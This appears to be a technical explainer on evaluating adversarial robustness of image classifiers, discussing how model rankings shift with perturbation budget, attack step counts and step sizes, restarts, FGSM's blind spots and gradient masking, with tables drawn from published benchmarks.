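Risse and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the ranking of two classifiers reverses when the budget doubles. Both classifiers separate the same points perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a squiggly one. Half of the points are within ε of the smooth boundary, and the rest are more than 2ε away from it. The squiggly boundary is between ε and 2ε from every point. At a budget of ε, the squiggly classifier has a robust error of 0% and the smooth one has 50%. At 2ε, the squiggly classifier's robust error rises to 100%, while the smooth one's stays at 50%.

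Testing at more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of budgets and any choice of which of two classifiers wins at each, some dataset and pair of classifiers will produce exactly those winners.

The proof needs only points on a line, as in this small example with distances in units of 1/255. Classifier A has its boundary at 0 and classifier B at 20, and both assign class 0 to the left of their boundary and class 1 to the right. There are two points of class 0 at −3, one point of class 1 at 21 and two more at 26. Both classifiers get all five right. The class 0 points are close only to A's boundary and the class 1 points only to B's, so the two error curves can be set independently. At 2/255, A has an error of 0% and B 20%. At 4/255, A has 40% and B 20%, and at 8/255, A has 40% and B 60%. A therefore has the lower error at 2/255 and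 8/255, but B has the lower error at 4/255. With more points, the ranking can switch any number of times.

This result shows only what is possible. Nobody trains image classifiers to produce such curves, and experiments are needed to find out how often real curves cross.

### Crossings in larger benchmarks

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, had already run a much larger comparison, with 15 attacks and 16 defended or undefended models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The attacks ranged from white-box methods with full access to the network to methods that use only its predicted labels. For each pairing, they plotted accuracy against ε at a fixed number of iterations or queries, and against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed ε. Attacks that already minimise the perturbation gave the ε curve directly. For the others, Dong and colleagues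 ran a binary search on each image for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded.

The clearest reversal they found was between two CIFAR-10 models, both trained against attacks of 8/255. One was the standard adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other was trained with TRADES, which minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty on how much an attack can change the model's output. Under white-box attacks, the TRADES model was more accurate at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255).

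The accuracy curves for standard adversarial training and TRADES cross at least twice. Standard adversarial training was ahead on clean images, 87.3% to 84.9%, but TRADES led by 8.5 points under BIM at 8/255. Standard adversarial training regained the lead at an epsilon somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15.

The second crossing probably matters less in practice. A budget of 0.15 is almost five times the one the models were trained for, and they classify few images correctly under attack at that size. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 images of different classes in their sample of 10,000 were 0.27 apart. An attacker who can change each image by half that distance, 0.135, can turn both into the same picture, so at 0.15 no classifier can get every image right under attack.

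In a newer check, Scionis and colleagues ranked their models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. But only one pair of models had l-infinity curves that crossed above the standard budget, so most of the movement was probably at smaller budgets. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by five places or more. That group includes networks trained for l-infinity, l2, l1 and l0 (which counts the changed pixels), and this mix makes crossings more likely. The l2 result is also weak evidence about l-infinity, since Risse and colleagues show that two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in l2 but never in l-infinity.

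The standard budgets did much better as a summary of the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues also scored each model by the area under its robustness curve, which is the same thing as the average distance $d_i$. On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, this ranking and AutoAttack's ranking at 8/255 disagree on only 3 of 190 pairs, with 5 more tied at 8/255. On ImageNet, the area ranking and the ranking at 4/255 disagree on 4 of 45 pairs, a tau of 0.82. Three of those four involve one model, listed as Rodriguez-Munoz, which is first at 4/255 and fourth by area. (Its lead over the second model at 4/255 was a single image out of 1,000.)

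The robust accuracies of these models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 range from 0% to 68%, so rankings at different epsilons can easily agree. A paper that proposes a new training method usually compares it with a few methods of similar robust accuracy, and a ranking of such similar models is much less likely to be stable.

### Clean accuracy decides the order at small budgets

Every accuracy curve starts at the model's clean accuracy. If one model is more accurate than another on clean images, it must also be ahead at some very small ε. It loses that lead if more of its images are close to a decision boundary. Between two budgets $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, model A's lead over model B changes by

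$$\big[R_A(\varepsilon_2) - R_B(\varepsilon_2)\big] - \big[R_A(\varepsilon_1) - R_B(\varepsilon_1)\big] = \text{loss}_B - \text{loss}_A ,$$

where each loss is the share of test images that the model gets right at $\varepsilon_1$ and wrong at $\varepsilon_2$. The order reverses when A's loss exceeds B's by more than A's lead at $\varepsilon_1$.

An undefended network's lead on clean images disappears at a very small epsilon. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The undefended network was more accurate on clean images (91.7% vs. 74.4%) but much less accurate at an epsilon of 1/255 (39.2% vs. 68.3%).

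Among adversarially trained models the lead can last much longer. Redgrave and Czajka compared their own method, SIP-AT, with four others on three datasets and two architectures for each, with five training runs of every combination. They tested with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. SIP-AT leaves the most important pixels of each training image untouched. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) trains on the mildest perturbations that still cause an error, and PART gives unimportant pixels a smaller budget. The training budget was nominally 8/255 throughout. These are their average accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes:

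| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP-AT | 58.97% | 50.46% | 42.67% | 29.14% | 11.79% |
| FAT | 58.27% | 49.94% | 42.00% | 28.75% | 11.70% |
| TRADES | 54.76% | 47.30% | 41.20% | 30.63% | 15.54% |
| Standard adversarial training | 53.98% | 47.05% | 40.75% | 29.83% | 14.76% |
| PART | 52.88% | 46.33% | 40.28% | 29.69% | 14.48% |

The methods rank in the same order on clean images, at 1/255 and at 2/255. Between 2/255 and 4/255, SIP-AT and FAT drop from the top two places to the bottom two, and the order then stays the same up to 8/255. Kendall's tau between the rankings at 2/255 and 4/255 is −0.2. SIP-AT is 1.5 points ahead of TRADES at 2/255, but it loses 13.5 points by 4/255 while TRADES loses 10.6, which leaves SIP-AT 1.5 points behind. The standard deviations over the five runs are below 0.2 points for both methods, so variation between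 training seeds is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The top-ranked method changes with ε in four of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. In one of the four, the leader at 1/255 is ahead by only 0.02 points, well within the noise. The largest reversal at the top is on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, a wider and deeper network. There, SIP-AT leads standard adversarial training by 1.2 points at 1/255 but trails it by 9 points at 8/255. In the other two combinations, the same method leads at all four budgets. These are SIP-AT for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, although its lead over PART shrinks to 0.2 points, and FAT for one of the two architectures on a set of bird photographs.

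These results are better evidence about whether the curves cross than about which method is best. Standard adversarial training with ResNet-18 reached only 28.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* reports 52.6% for the same kind of network. That paper used PGD-100, which is weaker than AutoAttack, but the difference in attacks is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap. With better training, the curves might cross elsewhere or not at all.

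If the order at 2/255 is nearly the opposite of the order at 8/255, it matters which budget is more realistic. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether images of birds had been altered. More than 80% of answers were correct for images with changes of 8/255, and a majority were correct at 4/255, but people almost always missed the smallest changes. They conclude that robustness matters more at small budgets, where SIP-AT does best. Their argument is reasonable for a system in which a person checks the images, but an attacker has little reason to keep the changes invisible if nobody is looking.

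Göpfert and colleagues also define a curve that leaves out clean accuracy. Their margin curve shows how many images have some allowed change that alters the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. It starts at zero for every model, so a gap between models at small ε can't simply reflect clean accuracy. But a model that gives every image the same answer has a perfect margin curve, so the margin curve is useful only alongside the ordinary one.

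### Training epsilon against test epsilon

Adversarial training directly penalises only the errors a model makes on perturbations within its training budget. A model can therefore be robust at that budget and fail at a slightly larger one.

Durgule trained the same small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested each version with PGD-20:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
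|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The order at ε = 0.1 is the exact reverse of the order on clean images (tau = −1). The order doesn't change between 0.1 and 0.2, but the gap between the two adversarially trained models grows from 2.3 points to 60. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of that gap.

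The 8.35% is an upper bound, so the model trained at 0.1 does collapse. PGD-20 might overstate the accuracy of the model trained at 0.2, but it would have to do so by 60 points to reverse the order. The model trained at 0.2 also wins at 0.1, which is more surprising because the other model was trained at that budget. But this lead is small and only one accuracy is reported for each model, so a different seed might have given the opposite result.

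Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models trained with MMR + AT at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1, the training budget. They suggest that this could be a form of overfitting, in which training moves the decision boundary until it is just over 0.1 away from many images and then stops. Such a model would look excellent at its training budget but ordinary at a slightly larger one. A benchmark with one fixed ε rewards this overfitting, because developers know in advance which budget to train for.

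Measuring how a ranking depends on the test budget requires keeping the models fixed while ε changes. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) instead changes the models along with the budget. It adversarially fine-tunes CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written descriptions, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, and attacks each fine-tuned model at the same budget used in its training. This compares training methods fairly at each budget. But the models at 2/255 and 4/255 are different networks, so a change in the ranking between the two could come from the training, the test or both. Also testing the 2/255 models at 4/255, and the 4/255 models at 2/255, would separate the two effects.

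### Floors and ceilings

A large enough ε reduces every model to 0% robust accuracy, so the models can no longer be ranked. The standard ε of 8/255 already does this to most networks without adversarial training.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested whether defending face-recognition networks against attackers who try to reconstruct the training faces makes adversarial examples easier to find. With AutoAttack at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), nearly every model scored exactly zero, and the best scored 0.4%. They therefore repeated the test at ε = 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001, all smaller than one pixel level.

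At those budgets the networks differed widely, but their order depended on the budget. Among the five ResNet-152 networks for the CelebA dataset that had either no defence or a general privacy defence, the one with the MID defence ranked first at ε = 0.0025, with 13.9% against 5.0% for the undefended network. It ranked last at ε = 0.00001, with 57.4% against 81.8%. A researcher who moves to a smaller ε to avoid the floor still has to justify the value, because it can determine which network ranks first.

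Very small budgets have the opposite problem, because the attack has so little effect that the test mostly measures clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.00001, the four corresponding networks for another dataset, FaceScrub, had robust accuracies between 86.7% and 96.0%, in the same order as their clean accuracies. At 0.0005, their robust accuracies ranged from 0% to 89.9%, and two of the networks had swapped places in the ranking.

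Floors can also affect defences that work at smaller budgets. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) compares ways of protecting CLIP at test time without fine-tuning. Under PGD-10 at 4/255, two existing defences gave little or no robustness, and adding random noise gave none. The paper's own method, which alters each image to counteract a possible attack, still helped, but its developers had raised its number of steps to 5 for this budget. With that setting, clean accuracy was 5.5 points lower than the original CLIP's. When a defence's settings change with ε, comparing its scores across budgets means comparing different systems.

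A robustness curve can separate models that all have zero robust accuracy at one epsilon. Three of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. The areas under their curves were 13.5%, 10.3% and 1.3% of the area for a hypothetical model that matches the best of the 20 models on every image. The first two therefore had some resistance to small perturbations, and the third had almost none.

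## Does the ranking hold when the attack takes more steps?

The ranking usually holds once accuracy has levelled off. In one set of ten networks, going from 7 steps to 20 reversed the order of one pair out of 45. In a smaller set on another dataset, going from 20 steps to 100 reversed two pairs out of ten. Epsilon stays fixed in these comparisons, so any reversal means that at least one of the measurements was misleading.

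### Two different attacks called PGD-2

The effect of adding steps depends on the step size. Two steps of 2/255 from the clean image can change each pixel by at most 4/255, so with a budget of 8/255 this attack produces exactly the same images as it would with a budget of 4/255. Eight steps of the same size can total 16/255, which is more than enough to reach the 8/255 limit. The two attacks therefore differ in effective budget as well as in how well they search. If two models swap ranks between them, the reason may just be that their robustness curves cross between 4/255 and 8/255.

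Another common rule shrinks the step as the number of steps grows, with α = 2.5ε/$k$. PGD-2 then has a step of 10/255, which is larger than ε = 8/255. The first step from the clean image overshoots the edge, and projection puts each pixel back on it, which gives exactly FGSM's image. The second step recomputes the gradient at that image. Pixels whose gradient keeps its sign stay at the edge, while those whose gradient changes sign move back by 10/255, for example from +8/255 to −2/255.

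The attacks compare as follows at ε = 8/255, starting from the clean image:

| Attack | Step size | Total length of the steps | Steps needed to reach the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1 |
| PGD-2, fixed step | 2/255 | 4/255 | Never reaches it |
| PGD-8, fixed step | 2/255 | 16/255 | 4 |
| PGD-2, step of 2.5ε/$k$ | 10/255 | 20/255 | 1 |
| PGD-8, step of 2.5ε/$k$ | 2.5/255 | 20/255 | 4 |

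A random start makes short attacks weaker because it first moves some pixels in the direction that helps the model. On a linear model, one step of 8/255 from the clean image leaves each pixel 8/255 from its original value in the harmful direction, but the same step from a random point leaves it only 6/255 away on average. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Starting from a random point raised the network's accuracy from 55.8% to 63.6% under a one-step attack, but only from 46.4% to 48.0% under seven steps of 2/255.

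### How quickly accuracy levels off

Wang and Zhang also ran a comparison close to PGD-2 versus PGD-8. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the training attack. One used seven steps of 2/255, and the other used two steps of 8/255. They call these attacks PGD7-2 and PGD2-8, where the second number is the step size, not epsilon. The test budget was 8/255 throughout, and all the multi-step attacks had a random start.

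| Test attack | Network trained with 7 steps | Network trained with 2 steps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.0% | 56.9% | +0.1 |
| 2 steps of 8/255 | 53.0% | 53.2% | −0.2 |
| 7 steps of 2/255 | 51.2% | 50.5% | +0.7 |
| 20 steps of 2/255 | 47.6% | 46.7% | +0.9 |
| 100 steps of 2/255 | 47.2% | 46.2% | +1.0 |

The order changes between two steps and seven, but the networks were effectively tied at two steps, where the lead was only 20 images out of 10,000. Both lost almost 4 points of accuracy between 7 steps and 20, and about half a point between 20 and 100. Because their accuracy levelled off at nearly the same rate, the order was the same in every test from seven steps up. The two-step attack can cross the box, but it overstated accuracy by at least 5.8 points for one network and 7.0 for the other.

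Other models level off after different numbers of steps. Until a model levels off, part of its attack gap depends on how slowly the attack progresses against it. A ranking made after too few steps therefore places slow-to-attack models too high, even if they are no more robust in the end.

Wang and Zhang compared standard adversarial training with variants of their method, which changes the labels as well as the images during training and uses a one-step attack to save time. They tested ten CIFAR-10 networks. When the test attack went from 7 steps to 20, the networks lost between 3.6 and 6.8 points of accuracy. Only one pair changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.96 between the two rankings. One network in that pair led the other by 1.4 points at 7 steps and trailed it by 1.6 at 20.

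Their results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are less reassuring. These are the accuracies at a test budget of 8/255, where "bilateral" means their own method:

| Training | 20 steps | 100 steps | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, ε = 4/255, long | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.9 |
| Bilateral, ε = 4/255, short | 54.4% | 47.2% | 7.2 |
| Bilateral, ε = 8/255, long | 53.9% | 50.3% | 3.6 |
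| Bilateral, ε = 8/255, short | 46.7% | 42.0% | 4.7 |
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 42.1% | 1.1 |

Two of the ten pairs change order between 20 and 100 steps, so tau is 0.6. The second network in the table leads the third by 0.5 points at 20 steps and trails it by 3.1 at 100, far more than sampling error on 26,032 test images could explain. In the other pair, standard training is 3.5 points behind at 20 steps and effectively tied at 100, with a lead of 0.1. A paper that stopped at 20 steps would have reported a clear improvement over standard training that disappears at 100 steps.

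Wang and Zhang tested models on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, first using 10 steps of 1.6/255 and then 100 steps of 1/255. From a random start, a pixel may need to move as much as 32/255, but the 10-step attack can move it only 16/255. Their 101-layer network led an earlier 152-layer one by 0.9 points under the 10-step attack (18.0% to 17.1%) but trailed it by 1.0 point under the 100-step attack (6.3% to 7.3%). The longer attack can move pixels farther and also has more steps to converge, so the results don't show which difference caused the reversal.

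When accuracy levels off as an attack takes more steps, further steps of that attack would add little, but a different attack may still lower accuracy much more. Wang and Zhang's best CIFAR-10 network scored 63.7% against 100 steps and 61.4% against 1,000. Croce and Hein later tested what is evidently a released copy, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 26.9%, well below the 44.0% of a standard adversarially trained network.

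### Two more comparisons of step counts

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, compared 5-step attacks with 20-step attacks. They tested two kinds of network modelled on primate vision, both built without adversarial training. One samples each image densely around a chosen point and more sparsely further out, as the retina does, and the other combines crops of the image at several scales. With a step size of ε/3, a 5-step attack that starts from the clean image reaches the edge of the perturbation budget in three steps and has two left to search along it.

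On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the new networks' lead over the best ordinary network was about the same with 5 attack steps as with 20, at ε = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. It was also about the same when Reddy and colleagues kept 20 steps but cut the step size to ε/12. The lead was larger under five-step PGD than under FGSM, which takes one step. So a five-step attack seems to have been enough to rank the new designs above the old ones. The five-step results are weaker evidence about the order of the two new designs, since the better of them varied between experiments. The test set was also small, evidently 500 images, so the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 2 points.

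Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of attack iterations for eight CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and concluded that the order of two defences can depend on the number of iterations. In most of their experiments each BIM step was 0.15ε, so the attack needed seven steps to reach the perturbation limit. After two steps, the perturbation was at most 2.4/255. Early in a curve with this step size, additional steps therefore both allow a larger perturbation and improve the search.

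They also tabulate accuracies for FGSM and for BIM, the latter evidently with 20 steps. Of the 28 pairs of models, three change order between the two attacks, and two more are tied under one of them. Two of the three reversals involve an ensemble defence called ADP, whose accuracy fell from 56.0% under FGSM to 12.2% under BIM. The accuracy of a network with certified training fell only from 36.6% to 34.3%.

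### Is it good for a model to resist more steps?

Dong and colleagues consider a defence more resistant if it withstands more attack steps, so they favour one whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations over one that reaches zero after 10. This makes sense when extra queries are hard to get, for example if a service limits how often anyone can submit an image. The difference matters much less for white-box attacks, where 90 more gradient steps take little time on most image classifiers.

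Durgule recorded the step at which each image first fails. For each of the three Fashion-MNIST networks described earlier, 3,000 correctly classified images went through one run of PGD-20 with a step size of ε/4. With an attack budget of ε = 0.1, most of the undefended network's failures came right after the first step. Failures of the network trained at ε = 0.1 were spread over many steps, and many images survived the whole attack on the network trained at ε = 0.2. The average loss ended at 0.388 for one adversarially trained network and 0.440 for the other, and Durgule concludes that steps to failure separate the networks much better than average loss does.

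The comparison with the loss is weak because it mixes two perturbation budgets. Durgule compares similar losses from attacks at ε = 0.1 with a 60-point difference in robust accuracy at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the two networks' robust accuracies differed by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are unsurprising. Based on those accuracies, roughly 85% of the first network's correctly classified images and 89% of the second's should remain correctly classified under the attack. Much of the visible separation could therefore simply reflect robust accuracy.

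The failure step also depends on the step size. With steps half as long, an image that failed at step 3 might fail at step 6, although the model is the same. An image that survives all 20 steps may be far from any decision boundary, or the gradients may not be guiding the attack toward one. We can't tell which from the failure step, and Durgule ran no stronger attack that could show it. If many images fail in the last few steps, the attack is still making progress and needs more steps. The failure step is useful for checking this, but not as a separate measure of robustness.

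### Letting the attack choose its step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the only setting left to the user is the number of iterations, $N$. It begins with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole box, and halves the step when progress stalls. Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step to a point $z^{t+1}$, then combines it with the previous move:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\big).$$

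The second term is momentum, which stops the attack from changing direction too abruptly while its steps are large.

Auto-PGD can halve its step size only at set checkpoints. The first comes 22% of the way through the run, and each later gap between checkpoints is shorter than the last by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. For $N$ = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the previous checkpoint left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. At ε = 8/255, the step starts at 16/255, so four halvings would reduce it to 1/255.

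The schedule stretches with $N$, so a longer run takes large, exploratory steps for more iterations. Croce and Hein found that the loss then rises more slowly but ends higher. The first 25 iterations of a 100-iteration run therefore differ from a complete 25-iteration run, so a fair plot of accuracy against steps needs a separate run for each number of steps.

They first compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on four robust networks, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The fixed-step runs also used momentum and ran for 1,000 iterations, but at every step size their loss levelled off below Auto-PGD's. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations, and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

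The larger comparison covered 43 networks, with 100 iterations and five restarts for every attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. The average gain was small, since robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Changing the loss function as well lowered the average to 48.53%, so the loss mattered much more than the step size.

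A gain of less than a point on average would rarely reorder models that are far apart. But the best fixed step size varied between networks, and the results for one network could differ widely between step sizes. A paper that uses ε/4 for every model may therefore leave a much larger attack gap on some than on others. On most of the networks where fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD, the best step size was 2ε, which moves each pixel from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein compare this to a random search and take its success as a sign that the networks' gradients are misleading.

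### What restarts add

More steps continue the search from where it has got to, while a restart tries again from somewhere else. If a single run breaks an image with probability $q$, then $r$ independent runs break it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^r .$$

If a single run has a probability $q$ = 0.2 of breaking an image, at least one of five runs succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of twenty succeeds 99% of the time. If $q$ is zero, restarts don't help. Restarts therefore lower measured accuracy most for models with many images that break from some starting points but not from others. Two models can have the same accuracy after one run and quite different accuracies after twenty.

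On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues described earlier, running the 40-step attack with 20 restarts lowered accuracy twice as much as increasing the steps from 40 to 100, but it took much more computation.

For one of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the developers had used a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 iterations per image, and reported 52.81% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with far less computation. Enough restarts can evidently match a more varied set of attacks on some networks, but they do so inefficiently.

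### The order of images is not the order of models

Pan reports that, within each model, PGD-20 with five restarts ordered 500 validation images from hard to easy almost exactly as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.984. This seems to support PGD strongly.

This tau ranks images, not models. Suppose two attacks agree perfectly about which of 500 images are hardest, but PGD stops too early. On model A it breaks the 225 hardest images and AutoAttack breaks the 235 hardest. On model B, PGD breaks 230 and AutoAttack 232. The order of the images is identical for both attacks, so tau could be 1 for each model. Yet A leads by 55.0% to 54.0% under PGD and trails by 53.0% to 53.6% under AutoAttack. (These numbers are invented.)

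In Pan's results, four networks trained with the same method but different seeds ranked in the same order under PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-50. The AutoAttack ranking matched that order on three of the six pairs, a tau of zero. The four networks were within about half a point of one another under every attack, so they are effectively tied and the mismatch doesn't count against PGD. It does show that the ranking under PGD can stay the same as the steps increase without matching the ranking under another attack.

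The high agreement on images still suggests that AutoAttack's extra successes on these models were mostly against images that PGD had already found to be vulnerable or nearly so. A researcher could therefore use PGD to choose which images to test with a slower attack.

### When a cheap run is enough

During adversarial training, developers must choose which checkpoint (saved copy of the network) to keep. Running a strong attack after every epoch would be slow, so they usually run a short PGD attack on held-out images instead. Pan followed a protocol that attacks 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 after each epoch and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

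This shortcut probably works when training is healthy. Checkpoints from one run share an architecture and training method, so their attack gaps are likely to be similar and to cancel out when the checkpoints are compared. The order of Pan's four seeds didn't change between PGD-10 and PGD-50, although accuracy fell by 0.7 to 0.8 points. If the shortcut picks the second-best of several nearly equal checkpoints, that checkpoint is still almost as robust as the best one.

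The ranking can fail badly when a network's robustness collapses during training, which sometimes happens when the training attack has only one step. Pan tested one such method at short intervals and found that accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. A developer choosing by PGD-3 would have kept a network that had lost its robustness. Three such steps can reach only 6/255, short of the 8/255 budget, but Pan attributes the misleading PGD-3 result to gradient masking.

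Accuracy under ten-step PGD also sometimes overstated robustness. In one of Pan's runs, the selected checkpoint scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on the validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. In another, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% to the end of training, while test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%. Pan attributes the second gap to the network memorising the validation distribution, which a longer attack on the same images would not reveal.

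A short PGD run is therefore reasonable for choosing between checkpoints of one multi-step training run, as long as the chosen network is then tested with a stronger attack on fresh images. With one-step training, a short PGD run needs a second check, such as clean accuracy, which takes little compute to measure. In Pan's final CIFAR-10 tests, the two collapsed networks scored about 92.5% on clean images, while the healthy ones scored 79% to 81%. A sudden jump in clean accuracy during training is a good reason to run a stronger attack before keeping the checkpoint.

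## Why can FGSM overstate robustness?

FGSM's single step of size ε is the best possible attack if the loss is linear throughout the budget. A real network's loss is curved, so the step can pass over images that the model misclassifies and land on one it classifies correctly.

### A step that goes too far

Take a model with a single input pixel, and let $d$ be the change to that pixel. Suppose the margin, which is negative when the model is wrong, is

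$$m(d) = 0.2 - 20d + 400d^2 .$$

At $d$ = 0 the slope is −20, so FGSM increases $d$. With ε = 0.05, a straight line with that slope predicts a margin of −0.8, which would be a clear misclassification. The actual margin is 0.2, the same as at $d$ = 0, because the squared term adds back all that the linear term subtracts.

| ε | Margin predicted by the straight line | Actual margin after FGSM | Lowest margin within the budget |
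|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.025 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | −0.80 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The model is wrong whenever $d$ is between about 0.014 and 0.036. FGSM finds an error at ε = 0.025 but misses it at 0.05, even though the larger budget allows all the same changes. On a test set of such images, FGSM accuracy would rise from 0% to 100% when ε doubled, while true robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

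Two steps of 0.01 find the error within the 0.05 budget. The first lowers the margin to 0.04, where the slope is still negative, and the second lowers it to −0.04. Further steps alternate between $d$ = 0.02 and $d$ = 0.03, which are both errors. But two steps of 0.0625, the size given by the 2.5ε/$k$ rule, fail. The first reaches the edge of the budget at 0.05, where the slope has reversed, and the second moves back to −0.0125, where the margin is 0.51. An iterative attack therefore also needs steps small enough to follow the curve.

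For an image with many pixels, the margin after an FGSM-style step is approximately

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, s^{\top} H s ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the margin, $s$ holds the direction (+1 or −1) in which each pixel moves, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The linear term grows with ε and the curvature term with ε², so halving the budget cuts the error in the straight-line prediction to about a quarter. This is why FGSM and PGD tend to agree at small budgets.

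Running FGSM at several values of ε would catch the error in the one-pixel example. An image that fails at 0.025 also fails at every larger budget, so a researcher could count it as broken from there on. But all these tests search along a single line from the original image. With two pixels, the margin might be

$$m(a,b) = 0.2 - 2a + 0.1b - 100ab .$$

FGSM raises $a$ and lowers $b$, and the margin stays above 0.18 at every ε up to 0.05. BIM with steps of 0.01 begins the same way, but the gradient for $b$ changes sign after the first step, so the remaining steps raise both pixels. After five steps, BIM reaches $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.03, where the margin is −0.047, an error that FGSM misses at every ε in that range.

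### Gradient masking

Curvature is one reason a gradient can mislead. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term gradient masking for any defence whose gradients are no help in finding adversarial examples. They call the gradients obfuscated when the design of the defence makes this unavoidable, and they describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation that has no useful derivative. Rounding in a quantized network can have this effect.
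- Stochastic gradients come from defences that act randomly at test time. One gradient then reflects one random draw, and the next draw may need a different perturbation.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from defences that pass the image through a long chain of repeated computations, which makes the gradient far too large or too small to use.

A one-step test can overstate robustness, as it did for stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons on each run. Its developers attacked it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues instead took many steps, averaged the gradient over several random draws at each one, and corrected a numerical fault in the gradient calculation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

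Taking more steps doesn't help an attack if its gradients are wrong. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, which leaves the attack without a useful gradient to follow. A model that combined this encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy against its developers' own iterative attack at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% of standard adversarial training without the encoding. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

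They also list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

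Thermometer encoding showed a sign of gradient masking before anyone broke it. Black-box adversarial examples, made for a different network, reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. But Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients.

### How ADP tied with adversarial training

In the 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, FGSM badly misjudged ADP, an ensemble of networks whose training encourages them to make different predictions. Here are the accuracies of all eight models at 8/255:

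| Model | FGSM | BIM | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 4.1 |
| Standard adversarial training | 56.0% | 48.3% | 7.7 |
| ADP (ensemble) | 56.0% | 12.2% | 43.8 |
| Convex (certified training) | 36.6% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 31.2% | 3.2% | 28.0 |
| RSE (random noise and ensemble) | 29.0% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
| No defence | 21.6% | 0.0% | 21.6 |
| DeepDefense (regularized training) | 9.2% | 0.0% | 9.2 |

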